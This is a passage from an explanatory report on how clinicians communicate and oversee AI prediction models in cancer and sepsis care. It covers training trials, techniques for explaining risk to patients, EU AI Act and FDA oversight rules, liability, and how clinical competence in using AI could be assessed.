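The two groups became more precise about different things. Medical oncologists already gave fairly exact information about survival, but they improved by a median of 27 points on side effects. Surgeons and radiation oncologists improved significantly on survival, although their median change was zero, so the gain came from a minority of them. They did not improve on side effects and complications. The researchers suspect that these clinicians considered the tool's figures outdated or unlike the results in their own hospitals. If so, they may have been right to leave the figures out. A surgeon who knows that her hospital's leak rate differs from the tool's average should tell the patient the hospital's rate.

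After the training, clinicians used far more graphs, and when discussing curable cancer they stated more risks as counts of people. But they did not significantly increase how often they expressed uncertainty, gave a time frame or presented an outcome in more than one way. This is a weakness in a course built around a prediction tool, because an exact figure can sound more certain than a vague one.

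The questionnaires also showed no significant change in attitudes to using numbers, although the paper's discussion says the programme improved them. Clinicians rated their intention to use numbers at 5 out of 7 before the training and 5.5 after it. Clinicians who volunteer for a study like this probably already favour using numbers.

The assessors scored precision by how exact a statement was, so a wrong percentage would score as high as a correct one. A clinician who gave only the general picture because that was all the patient wanted would score lower.

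### What actors cannot show

Every clinician got both the tool and the training, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Clinicians' use of graphs must be due largely to the tool, since they had little to show patients before it. The training probably did more to get them to ask patients what they wanted to know. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to the tool, the training, both or neither. The results would matter to hospitals, because giving every clinician access to a website costs much less than sending them all on a nine-week course.

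The trial also had no group that repeated the consultation without the training. Clinicians knew the researchers were interested in how they explained outcomes, and some may have tried harder the second time.

Using actors as patients made the comparison fairer, because every clinician faced nearly the same patient. But the patients they played were easy to inform. Each was an accountant or an archaeologist who wasn't very emotional and had questions ready about survival and side effects. A frightened patient who has trouble with numbers might need a different explanation. Actors also aren't trying to learn from the information, so they can't show whether it was understandable. Nor can they show whether it led to a choice a patient could live with.

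Each of the 31 clinicians also recorded six consultations with real patients, three before the training and three after. Those 186 recordings, and questions about what patients knew and how they judged the decision, should be much more informative than the simulated consultations, but the results do not seem to have been published three years after the first paper. Van de Water (2024), in *Unlocking the crystal ball*, concludes that the programme "does seem helpful in improving communication about treatment", which is about as much as the simulated consultations can support.

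### Wording a risk

Researchers have not established a best way to explain a model's output to patients. Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Risky business*, searched the literature up to November 2019 and found only ten studies, one of which measured a clinical outcome. In that study, health workers phoned and wrote to people who might benefit from a statin and told them their individual risk of heart disease. Compared with people who were not contacted, more of them discussed treatment with a doctor, but their cholesterol was no lower a year later. The review covered only predictive tools, so it left out the wider research on explaining risk.

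Clinicians still have to say something. Van de Water and colleagues counted most of the techniques that follow, and the sample sentences are invented.

As in the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, the clinician first asks how much the patient wants to know: "Some people like figures and others prefer the general picture. What would help you?" The answer may apply to only one subject, since a patient may want every detail about the operation but nothing about survival.

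If the patient wants figures, the clinician can give a count of people, called a natural frequency, such as "Of 100 people in your situation, about 70 would be alive." With a percentage, the patient may not know what it is a percentage of, and may take a 30% risk of nausea to mean that he will feel sick 30% of the time. Counts are easiest to compare when they are out of the same number of people, so "2 in 100 and 4 in 100" is better than "1 in 50 and 1 in 25".

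Labels such as "high risk" can be hard to interpret. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 preprint by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 decision-support systems that clinicians or patients can already use. Only 35 of the papers on systems that sort patients into categories explained how the system did so, and 17 of those systems used arbitrary cut-offs.

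Clinicians also need to give the time frame of a risk, as in "That is five years after the diagnosis." A 10% risk of a heart attack is alarming over the next year but fairly ordinary for an older person over the next ten. Patients can misjudge such risks badly. In one study in the review by Walsh and colleagues, 95 people with type 2 diabetes estimated their risk of heart disease and stroke over one, five and ten years, and their estimates were 2 to 30 times too high. According to the review, a risk calculator combined with a nurse's explanation corrected these misperceptions.

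Framing the outcome both ways means stating the good and the bad result, as in "About 70 would be alive, and about 30 would have died." The second number follows from the first, but a patient who hears only about survivors may become too hopeful, and one who hears only about deaths may despair. Clinicians in SOURCE rarely framed outcomes both ways, even after the training.

A graph can help explain a predicted outcome if the clinician says how to read it: "Each of these 100 figures is a person. The blue ones are alive after five years." A study of 14 stroke patients and relatives, also in the review, suggested that such pictures conveyed probabilities well to people with different levels of health literacy. Another study found that patients needed something to compare their risk with. The cardiovascular calculator QRISK3 displays 100 figures and compares the patient's risk with that of a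 healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

The clinician also needs to be able to explain uncertainty about this patient's outcome ("I can't tell you whether you'd be one of the 70 or one of the 30") and uncertainty about the estimate itself ("The 70 could really be 60, or closer to 80"). The clinician can give the second explanation only if the software provides a range. Gray and colleagues found that 40 of the 130 systems expressed no uncertainty, and another 68 gave only a bare probability such as "risk of 70%". Without a range, an honest clinician would say that the figure is an estimate and that the program doesn't show how far off it might be, rather than make up a range.

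Telling the patient where an estimate comes from gives them a chance to correct it. The clinician might say, "This comes from a computer model built from the records of earlier patients. It uses your age and the stage of your tumour, but it doesn't account for the fact that you've lost a lot of weight." She should also say whether she agrees with the estimate, since the patient came for her judgement as well. Saying "I think it's a little optimistic for you, because of the weight loss" is more useful than giving a figure she privately doubts.

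Finally, the clinician can ask the patient to restate what they have heard: "I've told you a lot. What will you say to your family tonight?" Most people answer yes to "Do you understand?", whether or not they do. The SOURCE figures don't show how often clinicians asked patients to restate the explanation. The count of checks also included questions about what the patient had learned from an earlier doctor, which don't test the present explanation.

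### When the figures for two treatments differ

When a patient wants to compare treatments, clinicians need to do more than explain one prediction well. The models in the SOURCE tool were trained on data from patients who each received one treatment, and Kuijper points out that nobody knows how those patients would have fared with another. Patients who did not have surgery were often less fit to begin with.

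Suppose surgery raises five-year survival by 10 percentage points for everyone, from 40% to 50% in fit patients and from 15% to 25% in frail ones. Doctors operate on all the fit patients and none of the frail ones. A model without data on frailty will predict 50% survival with surgery and 15% without it. A clinician who mistakes the difference for the effect of surgery will tell a frail patient that the operation adds 35 percentage points, when it adds 10.

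Kuijper and colleagues built a model to predict what would happen to the same patient under either treatment, using statistical weights to correct for such differences. They also tested the existing SOURCE model, which was not designed for this purpose, and found its estimates reasonably accurate. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one early study of one pair of treatments, and the weights can correct only for differences that the registry recorded.

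A clinician can be more confident about the difference between treatments if it comes from a randomized trial. She might say, "Of 100 people like you, about 60 would be alive after five years with the operation alone, and about 70 with chemotherapy as well. So about ten more people would be alive because of the chemotherapy, and the other 90 would be in the same position either way." She could also describe the same result as "chemotherapy cuts the risk of death by a quarter", because deaths fall from 40 to 30. That is correct but makes the benefit sound bigger, so a patient deciding whether to accept months of nausea should hear the version with the ten people.

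### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose a 64-year-old man has a stomach cancer that a surgeon can remove. The tool estimates his chance of surviving five years at 70% if he has chemotherapy and the operation. This is a good prognosis, as Kuijper gives about 40% for Dutch patients whose stomach or oesophageal cancer has not spread. Before he comes in, the surgeon checks that his details are correct and considers whether the estimate seems plausible for him.

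The clinician begins by asking the patient what he already knows. He says the other doctor told him it was cancer and that they could operate. She asks whether he wants to hear about his chances and, if so, in figures or in general terms. "Figures," he says. "But I'm hopeless with percentages."

The clinician turns the screen towards the patient. "This picture shows 100 people about your age with a tumour like yours who have the chemotherapy and the operation. Five years later, about 70 of them are alive and about 30 have died. A computer model estimated that from the records of earlier patients. I think it's about right for you, but it's an estimate, and nobody can say which of these people you would be."

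He looks at the picture for a while and asks what the 30 died of. She says most died because their cancer came back, but a few died after the operation and some died of other illnesses. She waits in case he wants to ask more, and then says, "I'd like to check that I've explained this properly. What will you tell your wife when you get home?"

"That I've got five years," he says, "if I'm lucky."

"I can see why it sounded like that," she says. "Five years is just when we counted. Many of the 70 will live a lot longer. Some of the 30 will have died much sooner, which is why I don't want to promise you anything."

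"So it's not a deadline."

"No, it isn't."

She asks what he most wants to be able to do in the coming year. He wants to keep the garage going until his son can take over, so they talk about how long he would be away from work, what he could eat and what would happen without the chemotherapy. She prints the picture for him and suggests that he bring his wife next week, before he decides.

Until the surgeon asked the patient what he would tell his wife, everything he said had suggested that he understood. Without that question, he might have gone home and sold the garage. If he had not wanted figures, the surgeon could have said, "There's a good chance that treatment will keep you alive for years, but there's also a real chance that the cancer will come back." She should still have asked what he would tell his wife, since people misunderstand words as easily as numbers.

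### Training that reaches half the doctors

A German trial called PREPARED suggests that trying to train everyone in a hospital may change little. Lindig, Mannagottera and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a shared decision‐making implementation programme on patient‐centred communication in oncology*, analysed recordings from three cancer departments in Hamburg. The programme, which did not involve a prediction model, combined training in shared decision-making with individual coaching for physicians, information for patients and changes to departmental routines.

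The researchers recorded 74 consultations with real patients before the programme and 72 after it. Two assessors rated each for patient-centred communication on a scale from 22 to 110. The average score was 66.75 before and 66.47 after. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the score was 1.5 points higher after the programme, with an uncertainty interval from 4.4 points lower to 7.5 points higher.

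This is weak evidence that such training doesn't work, because many of the physicians received hardly any. The team sessions were meant to last two hours but averaged 50 minutes, and only 52% of eligible physicians took part. The researchers recorded whichever physicians were on duty, trained or not. If training raised a physician's score by eight points and half of the recorded physicians had taken it, the average would rise by only four points, which is well within the interval. The assessors also agreed only moderately, and some consultations covered little more than the next appointment.

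The scores for separate parts of the conversation are more encouraging. Physicians did slightly better at opening the consultation and drawing out the patient's perspective, though both gains narrowly missed statistical significance. The training had covered both skills but had not emphasized responding to emotions, and the empathy score fell slightly. This pattern could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if physicians learned only what the course taught.

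*Potential Adverse Outcomes of Shared Decision Making about Palliative Cancer Treatment* describes an earlier Dutch trial that had better results. Researchers randomly assigned oncologists to receive training in shared decision-making or no training, then recorded their consultations with real patients who had advanced cancer. The training took about ten hours and, like the SOURCE course, included two group sessions and a later follow-up. It had a large effect on shared decision-making, according to both observers and the patients themselves. So training can change how oncologists talk with real patients, at least when they volunteer for it and get several hours of practice.

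Lindig and colleagues doubt that more studies of whether training works would add much, and want researchers to find out how and when it works. Their trial could have helped if they had recorded which physicians attended the training. They could then have compared those physicians with the rest, although physicians who found time for the course may already have been better communicators.

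## What law and professional bodies require

The clinicians in the SOURCE trial volunteered for their training, but from August 2028 European law will require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee most AI software sold as a medical device. American law focuses more on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The federation of American medical licensing boards holds the physician responsible for any harm.

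### What overseers must be able to do

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. For a sepsis score, the provider is usually the software company and the deployer is usually the hospital. A doctor employed by the hospital is neither, but a general practitioner who runs her own practice could be a deployer.

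The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most AI software for clinical decision support, but not some simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A doctor who adds up a Wells score on paper isn't using an AI system, but it is less clear whether software that applies a fixed formula counts as one.

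The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the legal text on human oversight. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Overseers must be able to | With a sepsis score, for example |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that about one alert in eight is right, and notice when laboratory results stop reaching the model |
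| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that an alert may only reflect the doctor's own antibiotic order |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 25 means a 25% risk |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Treat a patient who has a low score but looks ill |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switch off the alerts throughout the hospital |

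Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that makes all this possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a doctor to check every alert or to spot a wrong one. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since the trained physicians in Lahore still did worse when the advice contained errors.

One person will rarely have all these abilities. A ward doctor can override an alert but probably can't switch off the system, and a surgeon with 20 patients a year has too few to tell that a model has become less accurate. A hospital could assign bedside decisions to clinicians and monitoring to a small team that sees everyone's results.

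Article 14 requires that overseers be able to leave the system unused and to depart from its output, so it covers both meanings of "optional". The articles are less clear on whether a hospital may require doctors to consult a model that a trial has shown to help patients, but it probably may, as long as doctors remain free to reject the output. Article 14 governs how the provider supplies the system, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.

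When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require this for medical predictions, even when the clinician and the AI disagree.

### What hospitals must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not set a standard for any of these. Authority matters because a nurse may recognise a false alert but have no power to cancel the tests that follow it. Support should include enough time to review the output.

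The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. To the extent it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think normal use endangers patients, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. This duty gives clinicians' reports some force, because a hospital can't respond to a dangerous fault just by asking staff to be careful.

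Hospitals must immediately report serious incidents, including any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health. A broken laboratory feed that keeps a dying patient's score low would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a missed case of sepsis would qualify if the model was working as designed and was known to miss two-thirds of cases.

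Finally, hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to find out whether a patient developed sepsis, but a hospital that had deleted its logs by then could not check predictions of five-year survival against what happened.

### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to check their output. It applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

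In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions together. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. If a hospital gives its doctors a short course and half of them still can't say what a sepsis alert means, it may already have met the new duty, though the old one might have required it to do more.

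When employers plan the training, they must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and which people it will affect, so a general lecture on chatbots would be a poor way to prepare nurses for sepsis alerts. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends training in stages, from the basics to the needs of each role, and advises employers to keep records. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. A hospital that formally complies with Article 4 could therefore still have trouble defending itself after an accident.

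The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was due to enter into force three days after its publication on 24 July. The weaker wording therefore took effect less than a week before enforcement began.

### Which date applies to medical software

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The later date, a year after the one originally planned, therefore applies to most prediction models sold as medical devices, but the earlier date may apply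 to a score used to decide whom an emergency department sees first.

Article 26 of the Act requires hospitals to ensure "necessary competence", which is more demanding than Article 4, but it won't apply to medical devices for almost two years. Until then, the Act's main requirement about what clinicians know is Article 4, which has just become weaker.

Some of the Act's requirements may never apply in full to medical devices. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some of them where device law already protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. This could reduce the provider's duty to design for oversight under Article 14, but the power does not extend to the hospital's duty to assign competent people under Article 26. Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. MedTech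 Europe (2026), which represents them, complained that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### The American test

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals, and must give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

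For a simple model, it is fairly clear what counts as reviewing the basis. In the head-injury model, a doctor can see that a skull fracture added 2.34 to the score and check whether the patient has one. But the second Epic sepsis model uses many decision trees, so a list of its inputs wouldn't show why the score had risen, or whether the doctor's own orders had caused the rise.

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the checking of a language model's answer into three steps. The physician has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the information attributed to them, that the answer's interpretation of them is correct, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The last two steps can take so long that Ashoo wonders why anyone would use the AI at all. A prediction model poses a different problem because no doctor can work out in their head whether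 a risk is 12% or 30%. The doctor can instead check whether the inputs are right, whether the model was tested on similar patients, and whether it leaves out something important. These checks help the doctor decide whether to trust the model for this patient, but they are possible only if the developer publishes the necessary information.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in guidance that is not legally binding. Under its 2022 guidance, software did not qualify for the exemption if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease, or if it supported time-critical decisions. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, which it thought more likely when software gives a single answer or the user has little time to consider other information.

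The FDA's January 2026 revision is more lenient. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The revision also seems more permissive about risk scores for decisions that can wait, such as whether to start a statin. Urgency remains an obstacle because a doctor who has to act within minutes has little chance to review the basis for a recommendation.

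The FDA does not check exempt software before hospitals start using it, so the clinician's own review becomes one of the main safeguards. That is a lot to expect, given how often physicians in the trials missed errors.

### One sepsis score in two hospitals

Suppose a company introduces a new sepsis score at a hospital in Lyon and another in Cleveland in late 2028. The score uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis and triggers an alert when that risk passes a threshold.

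| | Lyon | Cleveland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Must pass an assessment under device law and design the score so that people can understand, override and stop it | Probably needs FDA clearance, because sepsis is urgent |
| Hospital | Must assign competent overseers with authority and support, monitor the score, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and keep logs | Must report deaths that a device may have caused, but has much more freedom in how it organises oversight |
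| Clinician | Has no separate duties under the AI Act as an employee, but remains subject to national law and professional rules | Must meet the professional standard of care, and answers to the state medical board and the courts |

The FDA cleared the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool in May 2026, but clearance concerns the product more than the people who use it. The Cleveland hospital could switch on the alerts without teaching anyone how often they are wrong. That would be unlawful at the Lyon hospital, although an inspector might find it hard to say how much teaching was enough.

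Suppose a nurse in each hospital notices that a patient's score has stayed low while he gets worse, and the cause is a failed laboratory feed. In Lyon, the hospital must tell the company and the authorities and suspend the score if continued use would put patients at risk. In Cleveland, the response depends more on hospital policy and on whether the nurse knows whom to call.

### Telling patients about AI

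The EU AI Act does not generally require hospitals to tell patients about a prediction model. Under Article 26, deployers must inform people when an AI system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. An employer will have to tell a job applicant that AI is screening applications, while a hospital may not have to tell a patient that AI has estimated the risk of sepsis. (Data protection law has its own rules on informing people.)

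Some American states go further. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. California's 2024 law covers only generative AI. A message that such a system writes to a patient about their health must include a notice that AI wrote it, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Another California law requires health insurers to have a physician or another qualified professional, rather than AI alone, make any decision that care isn't medically necessary.

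Such laws can require clinicians to mention AI, but they can't guarantee a useful explanation. A line on a registration form might satisfy a disclosure rule, but it would not help a patient notice that a model had left out her recent weight loss. Some physicians would also prefer not to mention AI. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) feared that telling patients about an AI tool would advertise that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of".

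### The physician who answers for everything

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. The FSMB accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but the physician must still interpret the output and justify the decision. In a 2025 statement, the World Medical Association also called for a physician to remain in the loop.

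Under this rule, patients know who is responsible for their care, and doctors can't excuse a careless decision by blaming the software. The rule also fits existing practice, since doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory tests and colleagues' opinions. But a doctor has little control over a model's training data or the hospital's data feeds.

Mansi and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians, from residents to experienced specialists, about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The tool was not a prediction model, but the legal worries would be similar. The physicians assumed they would be liable for whatever they prescribed. One had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor was liable for harming a patient after consulting a colleague and departing from the guidelines. This physician expected the same result for anyone who departed from guidelines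 on an AI's advice. The comparison is reasonable, though a doctor can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning.

The physicians' fear of liability could make oversight worse. Several wanted to report the tool's mistakes to protect other patients, but worried that a lawyer might use their feedback against them. One asked what would happen if a doctor ticked a feedback box and the patient then had a bad outcome. Another, who didn't want to become liable for missing errors in the system, said "That's not my job" and would email the medical director instead. A hospital can't monitor a model properly if its doctors are afraid to record what they think of it, and the same fear could discourage them from recording why they overrode a prediction.

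Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends that doctors explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record. This might make them stop and think, but they might also see it as another signature that a court could hold against them. The interviewed physicians already knew this problem from drug-safety warnings they have to click through. A hospital that wants honest records should explain beforehand how it will use them and what legal protection they have.

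Fear of blame can also change treatment. Suppose a needless course of antibiotics does one unit of harm and treating sepsis early does four units of good. By the threshold formula, a doctor should treat when the risk of sepsis is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Only 12% of patients flagged by the first Epic model at Michigan had sepsis, so an alert justified examining the patient but was not enough on its own to justify treatment. Now suppose the doctor also fears being sued for ignoring a correct alert, and this fear adds 15 units to the benefit of treating sepsis. The doctor's threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 15), or 5%, and every flagged patient gets antibiotics, although about seven in eight do not have sepsis. Mansi and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' fear of malpractice claims often raised costs for patients without clearly improving care.

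The physicians may be wrong about the law, and 19 people's responses to a mock-up can't show how doctors behave at work. But a doctor who believes a feedback form is legally risky will leave it blank, even if that belief is wrong.

### Sharing the liability

Many doctors accept responsibility for mistakes involving AI but don't think it should be theirs alone. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, surveyed 498 physicians in Germany in 2021 and early 2022. Respondents could name more than one party that should answer for such mistakes.

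| Who should be responsible | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong treatment decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 63% | 66% |
| Device manufacturers | 57% | 52% |
| Hospitals | 37% | 39% |

For a wrong diagnosis, 312 respondents chose physicians and 285 chose manufacturers, so at least 99 chose both. The survey did not use a random sample, and 61% of respondents were radiologists, who have more experience of diagnostic software than most doctors. The answers show what respondents thought was fair, which may differ from what protects patients.

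The argument for shared liability is that the party best able to prevent an error should have a reason to prevent it. Suppose the laboratory feed in the Cleveland hospital failed on a Friday. The company knew that missing results made scores too low but never warned its customers. On Saturday the hospital's monitoring team noticed the fault but left it until Monday. On Sunday a doctor saw a feverish, confused patient, trusted the low score and sent him to an ordinary ward, where he died of sepsis. The company, the hospital and the doctor could each have prevented the death. If only the doctor is liable, the company and the hospital have less reason to fix what they control.

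One objection is that when responsibility is shared, no one may take it. The doctor was the only one of the three who saw the patient, and might have checked more carefully with no one else to blame. The family could also face a long dispute in which each party blames the others.

This is a good argument for holding doctors responsible for what they could see at the bedside, but a weaker one for holding them responsible for everything, because blame can't help a doctor detect a fault that nothing on the ward reveals. In many places, courts can order any one of several liable parties to pay the family in full, then let that party recover a share from the others.

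Gitau points out that the AI Act does not settle how clinician, developer and institution should divide responsibility. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, settles part of this by treating software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective program will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient will still have to show that the program was defective, which is difficult when a prediction model estimated a 10% risk for someone who then fell ill. The hospital's logs and the doctor's notes may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

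## Competence lists, training courses and hospital monitoring

The EU AI Act will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee most prediction models sold as medical devices, but it doesn't define competence. Medical authors have proposed many definitions, most of them too broad for a hospital to tell whether a particular doctor meets them.

### What 58 articles ask of doctors

*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 peer-reviewed articles on what doctors need in order to use medical AI. The reviewers searched three databases in March and September 2023, and two researchers independently screened 1,298 titles and abstracts. The review defines competency broadly, as the knowledge, attitudes, skills and abilities that let someone do a task excellently. The reviewers did not assess how sound the articles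 were. The review lists what authors think doctors need, but it doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors have these competencies.

Many articles recommend that doctors learn more about statistics and data, and learn to evaluate an AI's output and detect its errors. Others stress abilities that they predict no machine will master, such as empathic listening and noticing vague discomfort. Some recommend training in ethics, including how a model can carry racial bias. A few add that doctors should practise handling disagreements with an algorithm and keep up their practical skills.

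The articles disagree about how much of a model's inner workings a doctor must understand. Some recommend that medical students learn core computer science, while others argue that it is enough for someone to have validated the results. For prediction models, the second view is more convincing. A doctor who can write out the logistic formula but doesn't know that only one alert in eight is right will still misjudge the alert.

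The articles mostly describe the doctor's role in shared decision-making as that of an interpreter, who should tell patients when a prediction comes from AI and explain what it means for them, much as doctors explain side effects. The doctor should also compare the prediction with their own judgement and relate it to the patient's preferences and worries. Some authors fear that nobody can do this with an opaque model. This is less of a problem when the model gives a probability, because a surgeon can explain what "70 out of 100" means, and whether she agrees with it, without tracing the calculation. But she may be unable to say why this patient's estimate is lower than another's. Other authors worry about a new paternalism, in which patients obey either the AI or a doctor who obeys it.

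Many of the articles predict that AI will give doctors more time to talk with patients. Schuitmaker and colleagues doubt this, because a tool saves time mainly if the doctor doesn't have to check it. Human oversight requires that checking, so a model that needs oversight may save little time.

The Australian regulator of health practitioners is more specific than most of these articles. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, its August 2024 guidance requires practitioners to apply human judgement to AI outputs and to understand a tool's training, intended use and limitations. They must also tell patients about their use of AI, whereas the competency review describes explaining the AI when it matters to the patient's decision. But the guidance requires only "sufficient" understanding, so employers still have to decide how much is enough.

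### What an assessor could observe

Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, wants hospitals to turn general principles for AI into observable, auditable controls. For predictive AI, these controls cover what the model predicts and over what period, its calibration and thresholds, and how many alerts it produces. Hospitals could also define clinicians' competence through tasks that someone can observe and audit. The observable tasks in this table are suggestions.

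| Broad competence | What an assessor could observe |
| --- | --- |
| Knows what the model is for | Names the patients, the outcome and the time frame it covers |
| Evaluates its output | Says roughly how many of ten alerts are right on this ward |
| Understands bias | Names a group for whom the model works less well, and says what to do about it |
| Detects errors | Notices during a simulated shift that laboratory results no longer reach the model |
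| Handles disagreement | Records a judgement before seeing the model's, then gives a specific reason for any override |
| Explains an estimate | Tells a patient the risk so that the patient can restate it correctly |
| Keeps clinical skills | Judges cases without the model as well as before the hospital introduced it |

A short quiz could test whether clinicians know what the model is for, how often it is right and which patients it works poorly for, but the hospital would first need to know the answers for its own patients.

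Researchers have tried ways to measure some of the harder skills. In the SOURCE trial, assessors scored how precisely clinicians explained outcomes to actors, and other trials have scored shared decision-making with real patients. The Lahore and heart-sound experiments, which used planted errors, offer a way to test error detection. But none of these studies set a pass mark for competence.

A test with a useful pass mark needs more cases than most experiments have used. Suppose one doctor catches 90% of a model's errors and another catches half. On a test with three wrong outputs that requires catching all three, the better doctor would fail 27% of the time and the weaker one would pass 12.5% of the time. With 20 wrong outputs and a pass mark of 15, the better doctor would fail about 1% of the time and the weaker one would pass about 2% of the time. With a similar number of correct outputs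 mixed in, the test would probably take half a day.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding a model are easy to count but harder to assess. "Patient looks well" could also be true of someone in early sepsis. "The white cell count is high because she started steroids on Monday" is more useful, because a colleague can check when she started steroids and the model may not have that information.

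### What courses measure

A course that tests only knowledge can't show whether it has made oversight safer, because a clinician may know that automation bias exists and still follow a wrong estimate. The Lahore trials measured behaviour, but not the effect of the training. Participants gave better explanations to actors after the nine-week SOURCE course, and a ten-hour Dutch course improved how oncologists shared decisions with real patients. Neither result shows that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

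A Spanish project called NOVA plans to train psychologists to use prediction tools. In *Transforming psychological practice with precision mental health*, Roca, Noheda and colleagues (2026) explain that such tools can warn a therapist when a patient is not improving as expected. These warnings could be useful because, in research they cite, therapists substantially underestimated how many patients would get worse. The competencies they name include data literacy and critical appraisal. They also want psychologists to help decide how a service introduces and evaluates a tool, which the competency review emphasizes less.

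NOVA has four phases. The first is a survey of psychologists' attitudes, and the second is a randomized trial that compares therapy using a decision-support tool with usual care. The researchers then plan to build a model that matches patients with therapists, and finally to produce training and guidance. The trial's outcomes include patients' symptoms, functioning and dropout. The researchers also plan to publish a paper on the training's effects, but the only outcome they list for it is feedback on whether the guidance is usable and feasible. A psychologist could find the course usable and still trust a bad prediction. The researchers could learn more by randomly choosing some of the psychologists who use the tool and training them first.

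It is hard to show that a training course improves patient outcomes. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong estimate for one patient in ten, and training raises the share of these errors that doctors catch from 40% to 60%. The training changes the decision for two patients in 100. If a quarter of those changes prevent a serious harm, and 5% of patients would otherwise suffer one, the rate falls to 4.5%. A trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more if it randomized doctors instead of patients. Most hospitals will therefore have to measure doctors' behaviour instead, and should choose behaviour that clearly affects harm, such as treating a sick patient despite a low score.

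The timing of the course also matters. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system that gave clinicians Scout, a tool that uses a language model to search and summarize records. One of its lessons is that a hospital should judge its readiness by considering the product, training, support and staff access together. The study followed Scout for only 29 days after the whole system got access, which is too short to show whether staff remembered the training.

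### Whether doctors lose skill

Several articles in the competency review warned that doctors could lose skills they no longer practised, as pilots may when they depend on autopilot. In a March 2026 survey of 355 doctors and nurses, described in TechTarget's *Survey*, 74% expected loss of skill to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. The survey was about generative AI and measured clinicians' expectations, which may prove wrong.

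In the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, endoscopists working without AI found growths in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The uncertainty interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the whole drop was due to lost skill, the endoscopists were missing growths in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

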